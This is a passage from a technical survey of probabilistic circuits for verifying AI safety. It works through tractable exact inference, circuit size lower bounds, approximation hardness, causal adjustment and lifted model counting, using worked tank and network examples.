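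- It is structured-decomposable if it is decomposable and all its products split the variables according to one vtree. Here the vtree separates the sensor first, then the alarm, then the valve, and finally the operator from harm.

Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property" because a program can add the missing variables in polynomial time. The other three properties restrict what a circuit of a given size can represent.

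A product node treats its inputs as independent, but this doesn't make the variables independent in the whole circuit. Once the sensor is known to be faulty, the alarm gives no further information about harm, so the first term of T multiplies their probabilities. Adding the second term makes them dependent, since a ringing alarm makes a faulty sensor more likely. Peharz therefore describes a circuit as a hierarchy of mixtures, in which large distributions are built from smaller ones. A large enough circuit can approximate any distribution, but the size required may be impractical.

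### Why one pass is enough

To compute a marginal probability, the verifier has to sum over every variable it hasn't observed. Take a product node that multiplies f(y) by g(z), where y and z stand for two separate groups of variables. Then

Σ_y Σ_z f(y) g(z) = Σ_y f(y) (Σ_z g(z)) = (Σ_y f(y)) × (Σ_z g(z)).

In the first step, f(y) moves outside the inner sum because it doesn't depend on z. In the second, the inner sum moves outside the outer sum because it doesn't depend on y. If each group has ten yes-or-no variables, the left side has 2²⁰ terms, or about a million, while the two sums on the right have 1,024 each. The argument fails if f and g share a variable. For example, if f is 1 only when x is true and g is 1 only when x is false, their product is always 0, but the product of their separate sums is 1.

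The verifier can move the sum over all cases inside a sum node, because the order of addition doesn't matter. It can therefore move the sum through every node to the inputs, where the sum is trivial. An input that equals 1 for one value of its variable and 0 for the others sums to 1, as does an input that holds a full distribution. To sum out a variable, the verifier sets its inputs to 1 and evaluates the circuit once, which takes time proportional to the number of connections in the circuit.

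Two such passes give the probability of harm when the alarm is ringing. Both set alarm₁ to 0.9, alarm₂ to 0.05, and the inputs for the sensor, the valve and the operator to 1.

1. The first pass sets "harm" to 1 and "safe" to 0. Then R = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, and T = 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.118 = 0.001062.
2. The second pass sets both "harm" and "safe" to 1. Then R = 1, and T = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585.

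The quotient is about 0.018, as before. Peharz also shows how to build a new circuit for the distribution after an observation, with the same structure but different weights on its sums. Once the alarm rings, the weight of the faulty sensor rises from 0.01 to about 0.154, and the weight of the working sensor falls from 0.99 to about 0.846. A monitor can keep making such updates as observations arrive without making the circuit larger.

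Finding the most probable explanation also requires determinism. If only one input of a sum can be non-zero in any given case, the sum's largest value is that of its largest weighted input, so the program can replace every sum with a maximum. With the alarm ringing, the best case with a faulty sensor has probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.007938, and the best case with a working sensor has probability 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.043659. The program picks the second, in which the valve is free and the operator is present. Without determinism, several inputs could contribute to the same case, and finding the most probable case is NP-hard.

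| Query | Properties that make it tractable | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | Smooth, decomposable | One pass |
| Conditional probability | Smooth, decomposable | Two passes |
| Expected value of each variable | Smooth, decomposable | One pass |
| Most probable explanation | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | One pass |
| Product of two circuits | Both smooth and structured-decomposable with the same vtree | At most proportional to the product of their sizes |
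| Expectation of a function given by a second circuit | The same as for a product | The same as for a product |

Peharz points out that the term "exact" doesn't account for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. A verifier can avoid these errors by calculating with fractions, in which P(harm) is 59/50,000, or it can round up at every step. Rounding up can't make the result too low, because a circuit only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers. For a conditional probability, the verifier would round the numerator up and the denominator down.

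### Combining a world model with a specification

The tank's circuit included harm as a variable, so the world model already contained the safety specification. Guaranteed safe AI separates the two, and different people may write them. The verifier then has to combine two circuits. One gives the probability of each case, and the other gives a number for each case, such as 1 if it violates the specification and 0 if it doesn't. With those values, the expectation of the second circuit under the first is the probability of a violation.

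The second circuit can also take the severity of harm into account. Suppose an accident costs £10 million if the valve is stuck and £2 million if only the operator's absence prevented the valve from opening. The expected cost is 0.01 × (0.02 × £10 million + 0.98 × 0.1 × £2 million), or £3,960. This calculation has the same structure as the one for P(harm), with the costs as extra factors.

Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, worked out when such combinations are tractable. Two circuits are compatible if their products split the variables in the same way, possibly after regrouping. Two structured-decomposable circuits with the same vtree are always compatible. A program can multiply two compatible circuits by going through their nodes in pairs. If two products split the variables into the same groups,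 it multiplies the circuits for each group separately. For two sums, it multiplies every input of one by every input of the other. The resulting circuit is decomposable, so one more pass through it gives the expectation.

If the circuits aren't compatible, finding a decomposable circuit for their product is #P-hard, even if each is deterministic and structured-decomposable with its own vtree. Suppose one team compiles a world model and another compiles a specification, and each lets its compiler choose the vtree. Each circuit may answer its own queries in milliseconds, while the probability that the AI system violates the specification may be intractable to compute. The teams should agree on a vtree before compiling.

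An important exception is a function that adds up the outputs of several decision trees, a common type of machine-learned predictor. Vergari and colleagues showed that a circuit for such a function is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit. If a set of decision trees predicts the damage from an accident, the verifier can compute the expected prediction without a shared vtree.

Products of circuits can also become large. Multiplying two circuits with 10,000 connections each could produce one with 100 million, and each further circuit multiplies that upper limit by its own size. Vergari and colleagues proved that when a circuit is repeatedly multiplied by itself, the size of the result must in general grow exponentially with the number of factors, unless P = NP. A specification made of many separately compiled clauses could run into this problem.

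Their experiments with only two circuits were more encouraging. They learned deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits from 20 public datasets and found that a product was usually only slightly larger than the larger of its two factors. In a deterministic circuit, most pairs of branches can't apply at the same time, so the program drops those pairs. Most calculations took less than a second. The longest, which computed a measure of how much two distributions differ, took just over a minute and produced a circuit with more than three million connections. A verifier could use this measure to check how much a world model has changed after an update.

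### Exact causal queries

All these calculations assume that the model represents the AI system's action correctly. A circuit learned from past records may not, because whoever chose the actions in those records had reasons for them. Suppose the pressure in a plant is high 20% of the time. The operators always kept the plant running when the pressure was normal, but only a quarter of the time when it was high. If the plant runs, the probability of harm is 0.1 at high pressure and 0.001 at normal pressure.

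In the records, the probability of harm given that the plant was running is

(0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8), or about 0.007.

If an AI system keeps the plant running whatever the pressure, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208. The first figure is below a limit of 0.01, but the second is about twice the limit. The records look safe because the operators kept the plant off when running it was dangerous.

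The second calculation is an example of backdoor adjustment. It takes the probability of harm given the action and each value of the pressure, then averages these probabilities, weighted by how often each value occurs overall. This is valid if the adjustment variables, here only the pressure, account for every common cause of the action and the harm. People have to establish this from a causal diagram, since no calculation on the records alone can confirm it.

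An ordinary circuit is sufficient for one yes-or-no adjustment variable, because the verifier can treat its two values separately. Fifty such variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the circuit has to compute the whole average at once. Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, proved that computing this average is #P-hard even for deterministic and structured-decomposable circuits.

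The difficulty arises because, for each combination of values of the adjustment variables, the formula divides by the probability of that combination together with the action. One divided by a sum is easy to compute term by term only if at most one term is non-zero. A deterministic circuit has this property at first, but summing out the other variables can destroy it. For example, if two branches differ only in whether harm occurs, both are non-zero once harm has been summed out.

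Wang and Kwiatkowska solved this with a stronger condition called marginal determinism, under which the action and the adjustment variables alone determine which branch of a sum can be non-zero. This still holds after all other variables are summed out, so the query takes polynomial time. They also designed a type of circuit that meets the condition by construction. The answer to a query is a circuit that covers every possible action, so a verifier can compare several proposed actions without repeating the adjustment.

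The method was tested on five published Bayesian networks whose true causal effects are known. For each network, a circuit was learned from 1,000 sampled cases and used to estimate the effect of one variable on another. The estimates were compared with those from simple counting, which uses the frequencies in the data and assigns a probability of zero to any combination that never occurs in them.

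| Network | Adjustment variables | Average error, circuit | Average error, counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4 | 0.269 | 0.0143 |
| Sachs | 4 | 0.180 | 0.0219 |
| Child | 13 | 0.0802 | 0.135 |
| Win95pts | 59 | 0.0044 | 0.0511 |
| Andes | 202 | 0.0382 | 0.0982 |

The circuits did better than counting on the three larger networks, but counting was much more accurate on the two smallest. The calculation on Andes took only about 16 times as long as on Asia, although Andes had 50 times as many adjustment variables. Inference was always exact, so the errors came from the learned circuits, which had randomly chosen structures and were learned from only 1,000 cases. Even the smallest error, 0.0044, is nearly half of a 0.01 risk limit.

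Marginal determinism also has a drawback that matters for safety. Wang and Kwiatkowska proved that if a sum satisfies the condition for two sets of variables, neither of which contains the other, but not for the variables they share, it must give some combinations of values a probability of zero. A circuit designed to answer two different causal queries could therefore assign a probability of zero to an accident that can happen. Wang and Kwiatkowska avoid this by allowing only designs that don't force such zeros, so some pairs of queries need separate circuits.

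None of this is necessary if engineers write down a causal model themselves. They can represent the action as an input that the AI system sets, compile the model, and use the ordinary passes. The harder method is for world models learned from records of what other people or systems chose to do.

### Compiling probabilistic programs

Engineers may prefer to write a world model as a program, as Staton proposes, and let a compiler build the circuit. Two research languages, Dice and SPPL, support this approach. Dice turns every random choice into a weighted variable and the program's logic into a binary decision diagram, so that inference becomes weighted model counting. The tank model would take a few lines, with one random choice for each component and an if-statement for the alarm. SPPL, short for Sum-Product Probabilistic Language, translates a program into a network of sums and products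 much like a probabilistic circuit. An if-statement becomes a sum with one term for each branch. Unlike Dice, SPPL accepts continuous quantities such as temperatures.

Dice and SPPL achieve exact inference by restricting the programs people can write. In both languages, every loop must have a fixed limit. In Dice, every quantity must also have finitely many possible values. In SPPL, each comparison or numerical formula may involve only one random quantity, and a random quantity may set the parameters of another distribution only if it has finitely many possible values.

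Staton's braking program, which compares a random threshold with the distance to a pedestrian, fits SPPL's rules if the distance is a known number. If the distance is also random because it comes from a noisy sensor, the program compares two continuous random quantities, which SPPL doesn't allow. His polling program uses a random vote share as the probability of each vote, which neither language accepts. A short calculation by hand gives the exact form of the answer, so the restrictions exclude some easy models as well as hard ones.

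An engineer can often avoid them by rounding, for instance by allowing only 1,000 possible vote shares. Inference is then exact for the rounded model, but someone has to work out how far its answers are from the original model's. This is simplest if the risk only rises with the rounded quantity, as it might with the pressure in a tank. If the model rounds every pressure up to the next whole unit, its marginal probability of harm is a sound upper bound for the original model.

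## What compact circuits cannot represent

Exact inference in a circuit is only practical if the circuit is small enough to store. Size is the only obstacle, because every distribution over yes-or-no variables has a circuit with all the properties described above. That circuit is a sum with one product for each possible case, so it is as long as the full probability table.

A compiler may fail to find a smaller circuit because it missed one or because none exists. A size lower bound can show that none exists. Such a bound is a theorem that every circuit of a certain kind for a certain function has at least a given number of gates. If the same function has a small circuit of another kind, the two results together are called a separation.

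### How rectangles prove a lower bound

Suppose a plant has 200 machines in 100 pairs and is safe as long as at least one machine in every pair works. Each pair has three safe states, so the plant has 3¹⁰⁰ safe states.

The left input of an "and" gate might depend only on the first machine of every pair, and the right input only on the second. The gate then accepts every combination of the first-machine states that the left input accepts and the second-machine states that the right input accepts. A set of cases with this form is called a rectangle.

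A rectangle that contains only safe states can contain at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 3¹⁰⁰ safe states. If, for any pair, the left input accepts a state in which the first machine has failed and the right input accepts one in which the second has failed, the gate also accepts the combination in which both have failed, which is unsafe. So in each pair, one of the two machines must work throughout the rectangle, which leaves the pair at most two states instead of three. Covering all the safe states therefore takes at least 1.5¹⁰⁰ rectangles, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, and a circuit that splits the machines this way needs a gate for each rectangle.

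Keeping partners together avoids the problem. If the left input covers 50 whole pairs and the right input covers the other 50, one rectangle contains every safe state, and the circuit needs only a few hundred gates. A lower bound for all circuits must therefore hold for every possible split.

Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity*, found a general way to do this for DNNFs, the circuits whose only restriction is decomposability. Their argument has three steps:

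1. Pick a gate, and collect all the cases that make the circuit true by way of that gate. Given two such cases, take the values of the variables below the gate from one and all the other values from the other. The mixture also makes the circuit true by way of that gate, so the collected cases form a rectangle.
2. To get a fairly even split, start at the output and keep moving to the input with more variables, stopping once at most two thirds of the variables are below. At least one third are then still below, because each gate has only two inputs.
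3. Delete the gate and repeat until the circuit is never true. Each round uses up a gate, so there are at most as many rectangles as gates.

If a function needs a billion rectangles with fairly even splits, every DNNF for it has at least a billion gates. If the circuit is also deterministic, the rectangles can't overlap, which makes them harder to find and the lower bound stronger. Rectangles are also the main tool of communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each knows only part of the input, so Bova and colleagues could reuse results from that field.

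In some plants no split works well. Suppose each machine backs up several others, and the plant is safe as long as no two machines linked in this way have both failed. If the links form an expander graph, every group of up to half the machines has links to many machines outside it, so every fairly even split separates many linked machines. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) proves that for such formulas, which have one two-variable clause per link, the smallest DNNF grows exponentially with the number of variables. A safety condition that fits on a few pages may therefore need a circuit too large to use.

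The opposite condition, that some two linked machines have both failed, has a small DNNF with one "and" gate per link. This circuit isn't deterministic, because several linked pairs can fail at once, so engineers can use it to check whether harm is possible but not to calculate how probable it is. The circuits for a condition and its negation can differ greatly in size. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) proves this even for deterministic circuits that follow a vtree. Since the probabilities of harm and safety add up to 1, engineers can try compiling both conditions and keep the smaller circuit.

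### The cost of determinism

A compiled logical circuit needs determinism to give exact probabilities, because otherwise it counts overlapping cases more than once. Bova and colleagues used a function devised by Martin Sauerhoff to prove that this requirement can make a circuit exponentially larger.

The Sauerhoff function on a 100 by 100 grid of switches is true if at least one of two tests succeeds, one on the rows and one on the columns. A row passes if the number of its switches that are on is divisible by 3, and the row test succeeds if an odd number of rows pass. The column test is the same for columns.

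Each test is easy by itself. A flow chart for the row test goes through the switches row by row and tracks only the remainder when the current row's count is divided by 3 and whether the number of passing rows so far is odd. That makes six possible states, so the chart needs at most about 60,000 boxes for the 10,000 switches. A second chart handles the column test by going column by column. Joining the two charts with an "or" gate gives a small DNNF.

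The "or" gate isn't deterministic, because both tests can succeed at once. To make it deterministic, the second branch would have to cover only the cases where the column test succeeds and the row test fails, which means doing both tests together. A chart that goes row by row would have to track the counts of all 100 columns, which have 3¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Bova and colleagues showed that every d-DNNF for an *n* by *n* grid has a size exponential in *n*. The DNNF grows only in proportion to *n*².

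This result is proved by counting rectangles, so it is unconditional and holds even if P equals NP. Darwiche and Marquis had established the gap between DNNF and d-DNNF only under an assumption from complexity theory.

A verifier that needs only an upper bound can avoid the exponentially large circuit in this example. If the switches are independent, each chart gives the exact probability that its own test succeeds. The sum of the two probabilities is at least the probability that at least one test succeeds, and at most twice that. So the verifier can compute a sound upper bound within a factor of two in a fraction of a second, even though no d-DNNF of practical size gives the exact answer.

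The separation also matters less for probabilistic circuits learned from data. A sum node in such a circuit is a weighted mixture, so overlap between its inputs is part of the distribution, not a counting error. The circuit therefore doesn't need to be deterministic to give exact marginal and conditional probabilities.

### A map of the restrictions

*A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) shows that the same separations apply to circuits that add and multiply numbers. If a circuit has no negative constants, it can be turned into a logical circuit by replacing every non-zero constant with 1, every sum with "or" and every product with "and". The logical circuit has the same size and structural properties, and it is true in exactly the cases where the original was above zero. A lower bound on the size of logical circuits for a function therefore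 also applies to these arithmetic circuits for every distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the cases where the function is true.

They used this to compare eight classes of circuit. Some have only weak decomposability, which lets a variable appear under both inputs of a product as long as it is negated under both or neither.

| Restriction added | Circuits it is added to | Worst increase in size |
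|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Decomposable | Polynomial |
| Determinism | Decomposable | Exponential |
| Smoothness | Weakly decomposable | Exponential |
| Full decomposability | Weakly decomposable | Exponential |
| Full decomposability | Weakly decomposable and smooth | Polynomial |

All the exponential entries in the table are unconditional. The table also shows that weak decomposability is little help to a verifier. Weakly decomposable circuits can be exponentially smaller, but computing marginals from them in one pass also requires smoothness, and making them smooth removes the size advantage.

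Subtraction is more promising. Leslie Valiant showed in 1980 that allowing negative constants can make a circuit exponentially smaller, and the usual one-pass calculation of marginals still works. De Colnet and Mengel found that deterministic circuits gain nothing, since one can switch the sign of every negative constant. Much is still unknown about other decomposable circuits. The best lower bound they cite for decomposable circuits with subtraction is nearly quadratic in the number of variables, which is far from exponential. Subtraction also makes verification harder in practice, because rounding every step up no longer guarantees that the result isn't too low.

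De Colnet and Mengel did prove an exponential lower bound that holds even with subtraction, for structured-decomposable circuits. Their function starts at 1 and doubles for every linked pair of variables in which at least one is true. To see why it needs a large circuit, write its values in a table, with a row for each state of the variables on one side of a split and a column for each state of those on the other. A product of one function per side gives a table in which every row is a multiple of a single row. Mathematicians say that such a table has rank 1, and a sum of *N* products has rank at most *N*. One linked pair across the split gives the table

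| | Second false | Second true |
|---|---|---|
| **First false** | 1 | 2 |
| **First true** | 2 | 2 |

which has rank 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other. With *k* separate linked pairs across the split, the rank is at least 2ᵏ, so the circuit needs at least 2ᵏ products. In an expander graph, *k* grows in proportion to the number of variables whichever way the vtree splits them.

The argument works because a vtree makes all the products use the same split. Circuits without a vtree can use different splits in different branches, which can make them much smaller. *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (2015) gives a function for which SDDs, which follow a vtree, are exponentially larger than decision diagrams that can test variables in a different order on each path. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for probabilistic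 circuits in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, showing that some functions have a polynomial-size decomposable circuit but no polynomial-size structured-decomposable one.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of a badly chosen vtree. They generated sequences in which symbols depend either on their neighbours or on distant symbols, and trained circuits with a vtree suited to each. Circuits with the right vtree had an average loss of about 3.15 per symbol, compared with about 6.3 for those with the wrong one. On a mixture of both kinds of sequence, the best circuit with a single vtree reached 6.22. Joining two circuits with different vtrees under one sum node reduced this to 5.43. The same method gave no improvement on a standard collection of English text, so the theoretical advantage of dropping the vtree is hard to achieve in training.

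In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier can tractably multiply a world model by a specification when both follow the same vtree. But a world model whose dependencies change from one situation to another may be compact only without a vtree, and the verifier then can't use this method to combine it with a separately written specification.

### Easy marginals without a small circuit

Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos observed in 2011 that essentially every known model with tractable marginals was equivalent to a smooth, decomposable circuit, and speculated that all such models might be. Martens and Medabalimi found a counterexample in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014).

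Suppose a government can build a road between any two of *m* towns. It chooses at random among all the spanning trees, which are the networks that connect every town without forming a loop. The distribution has one yes-or-no variable for each possible road. Four towns have six possible roads and 16 spanning trees, while 100 towns have 4,950 possible roads and 10¹⁹⁶ spanning trees.

Despite these numbers, marginals are easy to compute. Leave out one town and make a square table with a row and a column for each of the others. Each diagonal entry is the number of available roads at that town, and the entry for two different towns is −1 if a road between them is available and 0 if not. A nineteenth-century theorem by Gustav Kirchhoff says that the determinant of this table, a standard quantity in linear algebra, is the number of spanning trees. For four towns it is

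det [3 −1 −1; −1 3 −1; −1 −1 3] = 16,

with semicolons separating the rows. If one road is unavailable, the determinant falls to 8, so the probability that a particular road is built is 8/16, or one half. For 100 towns, a computer can find such a determinant almost instantly.

Martens and Medabalimi proved that decomposable circuits for this distribution must nevertheless grow exponentially with *m*. They rewrote a circuit with *s* nodes as a sum of at most *s*² products, each of which splits the roads into two fairly even groups. Three roads that join three towns in a loop can never all be built. If two of these roads are in one group and the third is in the other, neither factor depends on all three, so the product can give the loop zero probability only by excluding either every network with the two roads or every network with the third.

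For 20 or more towns, at least *m*³/60 triangles are split in this way. A product that satisfies this many restrictions can be non-zero for at most a fraction 2^(−*m*/15,120) of the spanning trees. Together the products must cover all the trees, so *s* must be at least 2^(*m*/30,240). This bound does not depend on any unproven assumption. It also applies to circuits that only approximate the distribution, if the approximation can be made arbitrarily close without adding nodes.

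The constant 30,240 makes the bound very weak at realistic sizes. For 1,000 towns, it shows only that the circuit has more than one node, and it takes about 900,000 towns to rule out a circuit with a billion nodes. Martens and Medabalimi expected that a tighter analysis would lower the constant substantially. They also called the distribution "somewhat 'complicated'" and left open whether natural distributions also lack compact circuits. Their theorem proves that compact decomposable circuits can't represent every tractable distribution, but it doesn't show that any particular plant lacks a compact circuit.

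### One polynomial behind the known models

Determinants use subtraction, which ordinary probabilistic circuits don't allow. Broadrick and colleagues defined a larger class that includes determinants, decision diagrams, probabilistic circuits and networks of low treewidth. Their definition uses the fact that every function of yes-or-no variables equals exactly one multilinear polynomial, in which no variable has an exponent above one.

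For the tank, let *s*, *v* and *o* be 1 if the sensor is faulty, the valve stuck and the operator absent, and 0 if not. The polynomial for harm is

p(s, v, o) = s(v + o − vo) = sv + so − svo.

Setting every variable to one half gives ¼ + ¼ − ⅛ = ⅜. Multiplying by 8, the number of possible cases, gives 3, the number of harmful cases. In general, the sum of a function over all 2ⁿ cases is 2ⁿ times the value of its multilinear polynomial when every variable is one half. This works because each variable averages one half over all the cases, and the variables are independent, so the average of a product of different variables is the product of their averages. The product rule would fail if a variable were squared, since the average of *s*² is one half, not one quarter.

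The same polynomial gives the probability of harm if we insert the failure probabilities instead: 0.01 × (0.02 + 0.1 − 0.002) = 0.00118. Both cases need only a single evaluation, so a function has tractable marginals if a small arithmetic circuit computes its multilinear polynomial. In the class that Broadrick and colleagues define, only the final output has to be multilinear. Intermediate steps may contain higher powers as long as these stay moderate and cancel out, as they can when a program computes a determinant.

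All the tractable models they surveyed belong to this class, but some functions with easy marginals do not, unless FP = #P, which would mean that hard counting problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Their example consists of parity conditions, each of which requires an odd number of certain variables to be true. Fixing the observed variables leaves a system of linear equations. If the equations don't contradict each other, each independent one halves the number of solutions, so ten free variables with four independent equations have 2⁶ = 64 solutions. The elimination method taught in schools is enough to count them.

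Counting the solutions in which exactly *k* variables are true is much harder, and for this family of functions it is #P-hard. Yet every function in the class allows this kind of count. For the tank, a program can replace every failure with *t* and every non-failure with 1, then add up the harmful cases to get 2*t*² + *t*³. The coefficients count the harmful cases, two with exactly two failures and one with three. If the parity function had a small circuit in the class, the same substitution would solve a #P-hard problem in polynomial time.

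So better tractable models may exist than any now known. But a verifier might not gain much from them, because of a second result, which concerns virtual evidence. Virtual evidence is an observation that makes some values of a variable more or less likely without settling which is correct, such as a signal from an alarm that is right 90% of the time. Answering queries with virtual evidence on any of the variables means evaluating the multilinear polynomial at arbitrary points. Broadrick and colleagues proved that any function that allows this in polynomial time has a small circuit in their class. The proof assumes an idealised computer that handles real numbers exactly in one step, and whether the result holds for ordinary computers is an open question.

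If the result also holds for ordinary computers, no model that improves on the known class can handle virtual evidence in general. Such a model could still give the probability of harm once an inspector has confirmed that the valve is stuck. But a plant's sensors are noisy, and its estimated failure rates change as records come in. Accounting for either requires changing the weights on variables, and the model couldn't always answer queries with changed weights.

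### Approximating the model

Another way to avoid a huge circuit is to accept a small one that only approximately matches the world model, and then perform exact inference in the small circuit. This requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance between P and Q is

½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum covers all complete cases x. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If the distance is 0.01, no event's probability differs by more than 0.01.

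Even rough approximation is hard in general. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, proved that it is NP-hard to approximate an arbitrary distribution to within any fixed distance below 1/4 by a model with tractable marginals. The result covers every type of model, including types that nobody has invented yet. The proof turns a formula into a distribution:

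1. Add a new variable *y* to the formula, and consider the cases where either *y* is true and the formula holds, or *y* is false and all the other variables are true. Exactly one case is of the second type.
2. Give all these cases the same probability. If the formula has no solution, *y* is true with probability 0. If it has *k* solutions, *y* is true with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is at least one half.
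3. Ask the approximate model for the probability of *y*. With an error below 1/4, the answer is below 1/4 if the formula has no solution and above 1/4 if it has one.

Anyone who could quickly find such a model could therefore quickly decide whether a formula has a solution. Leland and Choi also conclude that small circuits can't approximate every distribution unless P = NP, but their proof shows only that a good approximation is hard to find, not that none exists. The difference matters little to developers who have to build the model.

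The gap between deterministic and merely decomposable circuits remains even when the circuits only have to approximate a distribution, and this result is unconditional. Leland and Choi turned the small DNNF for the Sauerhoff function into a decomposable probabilistic circuit. They showed that a circuit that is also deterministic needs exponential size to approximate the same distribution to within a distance of slightly less than 1/16. Removing the least likely cases from a deterministic circuit that close would give a d-DNNF that disagrees with the Sauerhoff function on less than a quarter of all inputs. Sauerhoff (2000), in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Combinatorial Rectangles*, had already proved that approximating the function this well takes exponentially many rectangles.

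The threshold of one quarter is sharp. The Sauerhoff function is true for about three quarters of all inputs, so a circuit that always answers "true" is wrong about a quarter of the time. Reducing the error below that by any fixed amount requires exponentially many rectangles instead of a constant number. In this example, tolerating error saves space only when the approximation is too inaccurate to be useful.

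### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose developers do find a compact circuit and prove that its total variation distance from the world model is at most 0.01. In the tank example, the true probability of harm is 0.00118, but the circuit's estimate could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.011, which could be above or below a risk limit of 0.01.

The proof still has some value, because adding 0.01 to the circuit's output gives a sound upper bound. If the output is 0.00118, the bound is 0.01118. That is low enough to meet a limit of 0.05 but not one of 0.01, and this proof cannot be used to certify a risk below 0.01 for any circuit.

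Leland and Choi show that relative error can be arbitrarily large. We can apply their construction to the tank by dividing the probability of every harmful case by 1,000 and scaling up the harmless cases slightly so that the total is still 1. The new model understates the risk by a factor of 1,000, yet its total variation distance from the original is less than 0.0012. If the harm were rarer, the same relative error would produce an even smaller distance.

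Conditional probabilities can be even less accurate. When the alarm rings, the true probability of harm is about 0.018. A circuit within a distance of 0.01 of the world model could shift 0.01 of probability from harmless to harmful cases in which the alarm rings, and so give 0.011062 / 0.0585, or about 0.19. It could also give 0. Leland and Choi proved that no bound on the distance alone limits this error for every possible observation, because an observation may be very rare.

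Conversely, if every marginal is correct to within a factor of 1 + ε, the total variation distance is at most ε/2. A small distance is therefore necessary for every risk estimate to be accurate, but not sufficient.

The total variation distance alone can guarantee the tank's probability of harm to within 10% only if it is at most 0.000118. Developers usually train circuits to reduce a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence, so to guarantee 0.000118 this way, developers would have to prove that the divergence is below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. For the same 10% guarantee on a one-in-a-billion disaster, they would have to prove that it is below 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

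## Exact inference over many similar objects

The circuits described so far have a separate variable for every component. A world model of a hospital or a computer network may cover thousands of patients or machines that all follow the same rules, and engineers would want to write each rule only once. Lifted inference is exact inference that uses this repetition by handling interchangeable objects as a group rather than one by one.

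### Counting the worlds that obey a rule

Suppose a network has *n* machines, and the world model contains the rule "if x is compromised and linked to y, then y is compromised" for any machines x and y. Each machine is either compromised or not, and each ordered pair of machines, including a machine paired with itself, is either linked or not. That makes *n* + *n*² yes-or-no facts. With 100 machines, there are 10,100 facts, so there are 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ possible worlds.

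Counting the worlds that obey the rule is nevertheless easy. If *k* machines are compromised, the rule forbids any link from one of them to one of the other *n* − *k*. This rules out *k*(*n* − *k*) links and leaves the rest free. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* machines out of *n*, the count is

Σₖ C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(*n*² − *k*(*n* − *k*)), with *k* running from 0 to *n*.

For two machines this gives 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 of the 64 possible worlds. For 100 machines the sum has only 101 terms, because only the number of compromised machines matters, not which ones they are.

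Weighted first-order model counting (WFOMC) generalises this calculation. First-order logic is a language for rules about "every" object or "some" object. WFOMC takes a sentence in this language, the number of objects, and two weights for each property or relation, one for when it is true and one for when it is false. As in the weighted model counting that compiled circuits perform, a world's weight is the product of the weights of its facts, and the answer is the total weight of the worlds in which the sentence is true.

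The probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds that obey the sentence and contain the event, divided by the total weight of all worlds that obey the sentence. Kůla, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence*, list several kinds of probabilistic model that reduce to WFOMC in this way. One is the Markov logic network, whose rules can have exceptions. Each case in which such a rule holds multiplies the world's weight by a fixed factor, so exceptions make a world less likely but not impossible.

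This division can mislead engineers who read a rule as a description of cause and effect. Suppose there are two machines, each compromised with probability 0.1, and each possible link between them exists with probability 0.5. The worlds that obey the rule have a total weight of 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.91, and those in which the first machine is compromised have a weight of 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.055. Dividing 0.055 by 0.91 gives a probability of about 0.06 that the first machine is compromised, down from 0.1. The probability falls because the rule, which was meant to describe an attack that spreads, only removes the worlds in which an attack fails to spread.

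A better model has two properties, "compromised at the start" and "compromised at the end". A machine is compromised at the end if it, or some machine with a link to it, was compromised at the start. The probability that a machine is compromised at the end is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.145, more than twice the other figure. Both calculations are exact, but only the second gives the probability the verifier asked for.

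### Sorting objects into cells

The sum over *k* is a special case of an algorithm that Paul Beame and colleagues published in 2015. Tóth, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains*, describe it in roughly these steps:

1. List the cells. A cell is a full description of one object by itself. In the network there are four, since a machine may or may not be compromised and may or may not have a link to itself.
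2. For every pair of cells, add up the weights of all permitted ways to relate an object in one to an object in the other. Two compromised machines can have a link in either direction, both or neither, which makes four ways. A compromised machine and a clean one have only two, because the link from the first to the second must be absent.
3. For every way to divide the *n* objects among the cells by number, multiply together the weights of the objects and of all the pairs, and multiply by the number of ways to choose which objects go where. Add up the results.

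This works for sentences with two variables because they restrict only two objects at a time. Once every object has a cell, the choices for one pair don't affect the choices for any other pair. With three variables, the choices are no longer independent. A rule about x, y and z applies to machines 1, 2 and 3 and also to machines 1, 2 and 4, and both cases involve the link between machines 1 and 2.

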